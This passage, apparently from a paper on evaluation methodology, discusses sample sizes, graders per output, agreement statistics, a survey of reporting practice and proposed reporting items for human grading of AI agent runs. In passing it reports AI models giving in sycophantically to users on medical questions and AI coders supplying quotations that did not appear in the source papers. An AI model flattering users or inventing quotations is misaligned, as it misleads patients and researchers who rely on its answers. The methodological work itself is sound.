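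The sample also needs enough failures. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of AI models that give in to users on medical questions, aimed for 480 answers, half of them labelled sycophantic by a machine judge, so that chance agreement would be about 50%. The sample fell slightly short of this target because the models rarely gave in on two of the ten medical questions. Two people labelled the answers and settled their differences. The kappa between their final labels and the machine judge's was 0.866, which applies only to this balanced sample.

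Researchers studying format could use the reference verdicts to balance the sample between passes and failures. If only 5% of 400 outputs are failures, graders have 20 to find, and an estimated detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 points. With 200 failures, the margin would be about 7 points.

It is less clear whether researchers should score more outputs or have more graders score each one. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two AI models and found that, for the same total number of scores, using fewer outputs with more graders each could give more reproducible results, sometimes with as many as 100 scores per output. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* also accounted for the habits that graders carry from one output to the next. This raised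 the best number of graders per output from 40 to 100 in one data set and from 9 to 20 in another. Both papers are about detecting which model is better, so these numbers don't apply directly to agreement between formats, but they suggest that two graders per output may be too few when people's opinions vary widely.

Grading 400 outputs in two formats, with two graders per output in each format, would require 1,600 gradings. At 11 minutes each, the average for the freelance projects discussed earlier, this would take about 290 hours. At an hour each, which is closer to the time experts spent on professional files, it would take 1,600 hours, not counting the reference verdicts.

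### Current practice

Many evaluations don't report even basic agreement. Caban's survey, published in August 2026, covered 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related subjects.

| What the paper reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| No measure of agreement between graders | 26 |
| Raw agreement only | 5 |
| A chance-corrected coefficient that didn't suit the study's design | 11 |
| A suitable coefficient, but no threshold or reason for choosing it | 2 |
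| A suitable coefficient with a threshold and reasons | 11 |

Caban counts 26 papers with no chance-corrected statistic. By his own categories the count should be 31, because another five papers reported only raw agreement, which doesn't correct for chance. But not all of these papers had agreement to report. Five of the 55 ran no grading study of their own, and some well-known benchmarks score agents with automatic tests, such as running the code an agent wrote.

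The survey's four coders, working independently, agreed well on which statistic each paper reported (alpha = 0.834) but much less on whether that statistic was appropriate (alpha = 0.536). The count of papers without a statistic is therefore more trustworthy than Caban's claim that about 80% of the papers used unsuitable, incomplete or no statistics. That share ranged from 61% to 84% depending on the coder.

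Three of the four coders were AI models, and the fourth was Caban, so even the alpha of 0.834 doesn't show that two people would agree. The models had to quote the passages that supported their answers, and 8–10% of the quotations didn't appear in the papers.

Caban chose papers to illustrate particular practices and failures, so the percentages don't estimate how common these are in the whole field. The survey also didn't record which format graders saw, so it can't show how many papers described the format.

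### What reports should state

The standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Three of them apply when people grade the answers.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | How many there were, how the researchers recruited them, and any training |
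| Grading process | The instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blinded | The number of independent graders per item, and how the researchers settled disagreements |
| Agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a statement that none is suitable and a description of the disagreements |

The minimum for agreement is weak, since a report can meet it by calling agreement "high" without giving a number. The example text for full credit could also be clearer. In it, three graders discussed every question on which their scores differed and excluded the 7% of responses they couldn't agree on. The text gives an alpha of 0.81 but doesn't say whether the researchers calculated it before or after the discussion, which could change it a lot.

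None of the three criteria asks what form the answers took when graders saw them. This may not matter much for the written answers that STREAM mainly covers, but it matters for agent runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect others to extend the standard to new areas. A version for agents should ask reports to state:

- exactly what graders saw, including whether the transcript was complete and who or what selected any screenshots
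- who wrote any summary, and whether it was the agent being graded
- whether graders could open the finished files or the live website, and how often they did
- which rubric items the format left unanswerable, and how graders had to score them
- whether graders saw a machine judge's verdict, and at what stage
- how long graders spent on each output
- how the researchers assigned graders to formats, if there was more than one
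- the counts of each score and the agreement for each item in each format, calculated before any discussion
- how often graders in each format matched a reference verdict, and what evidence that verdict was based on
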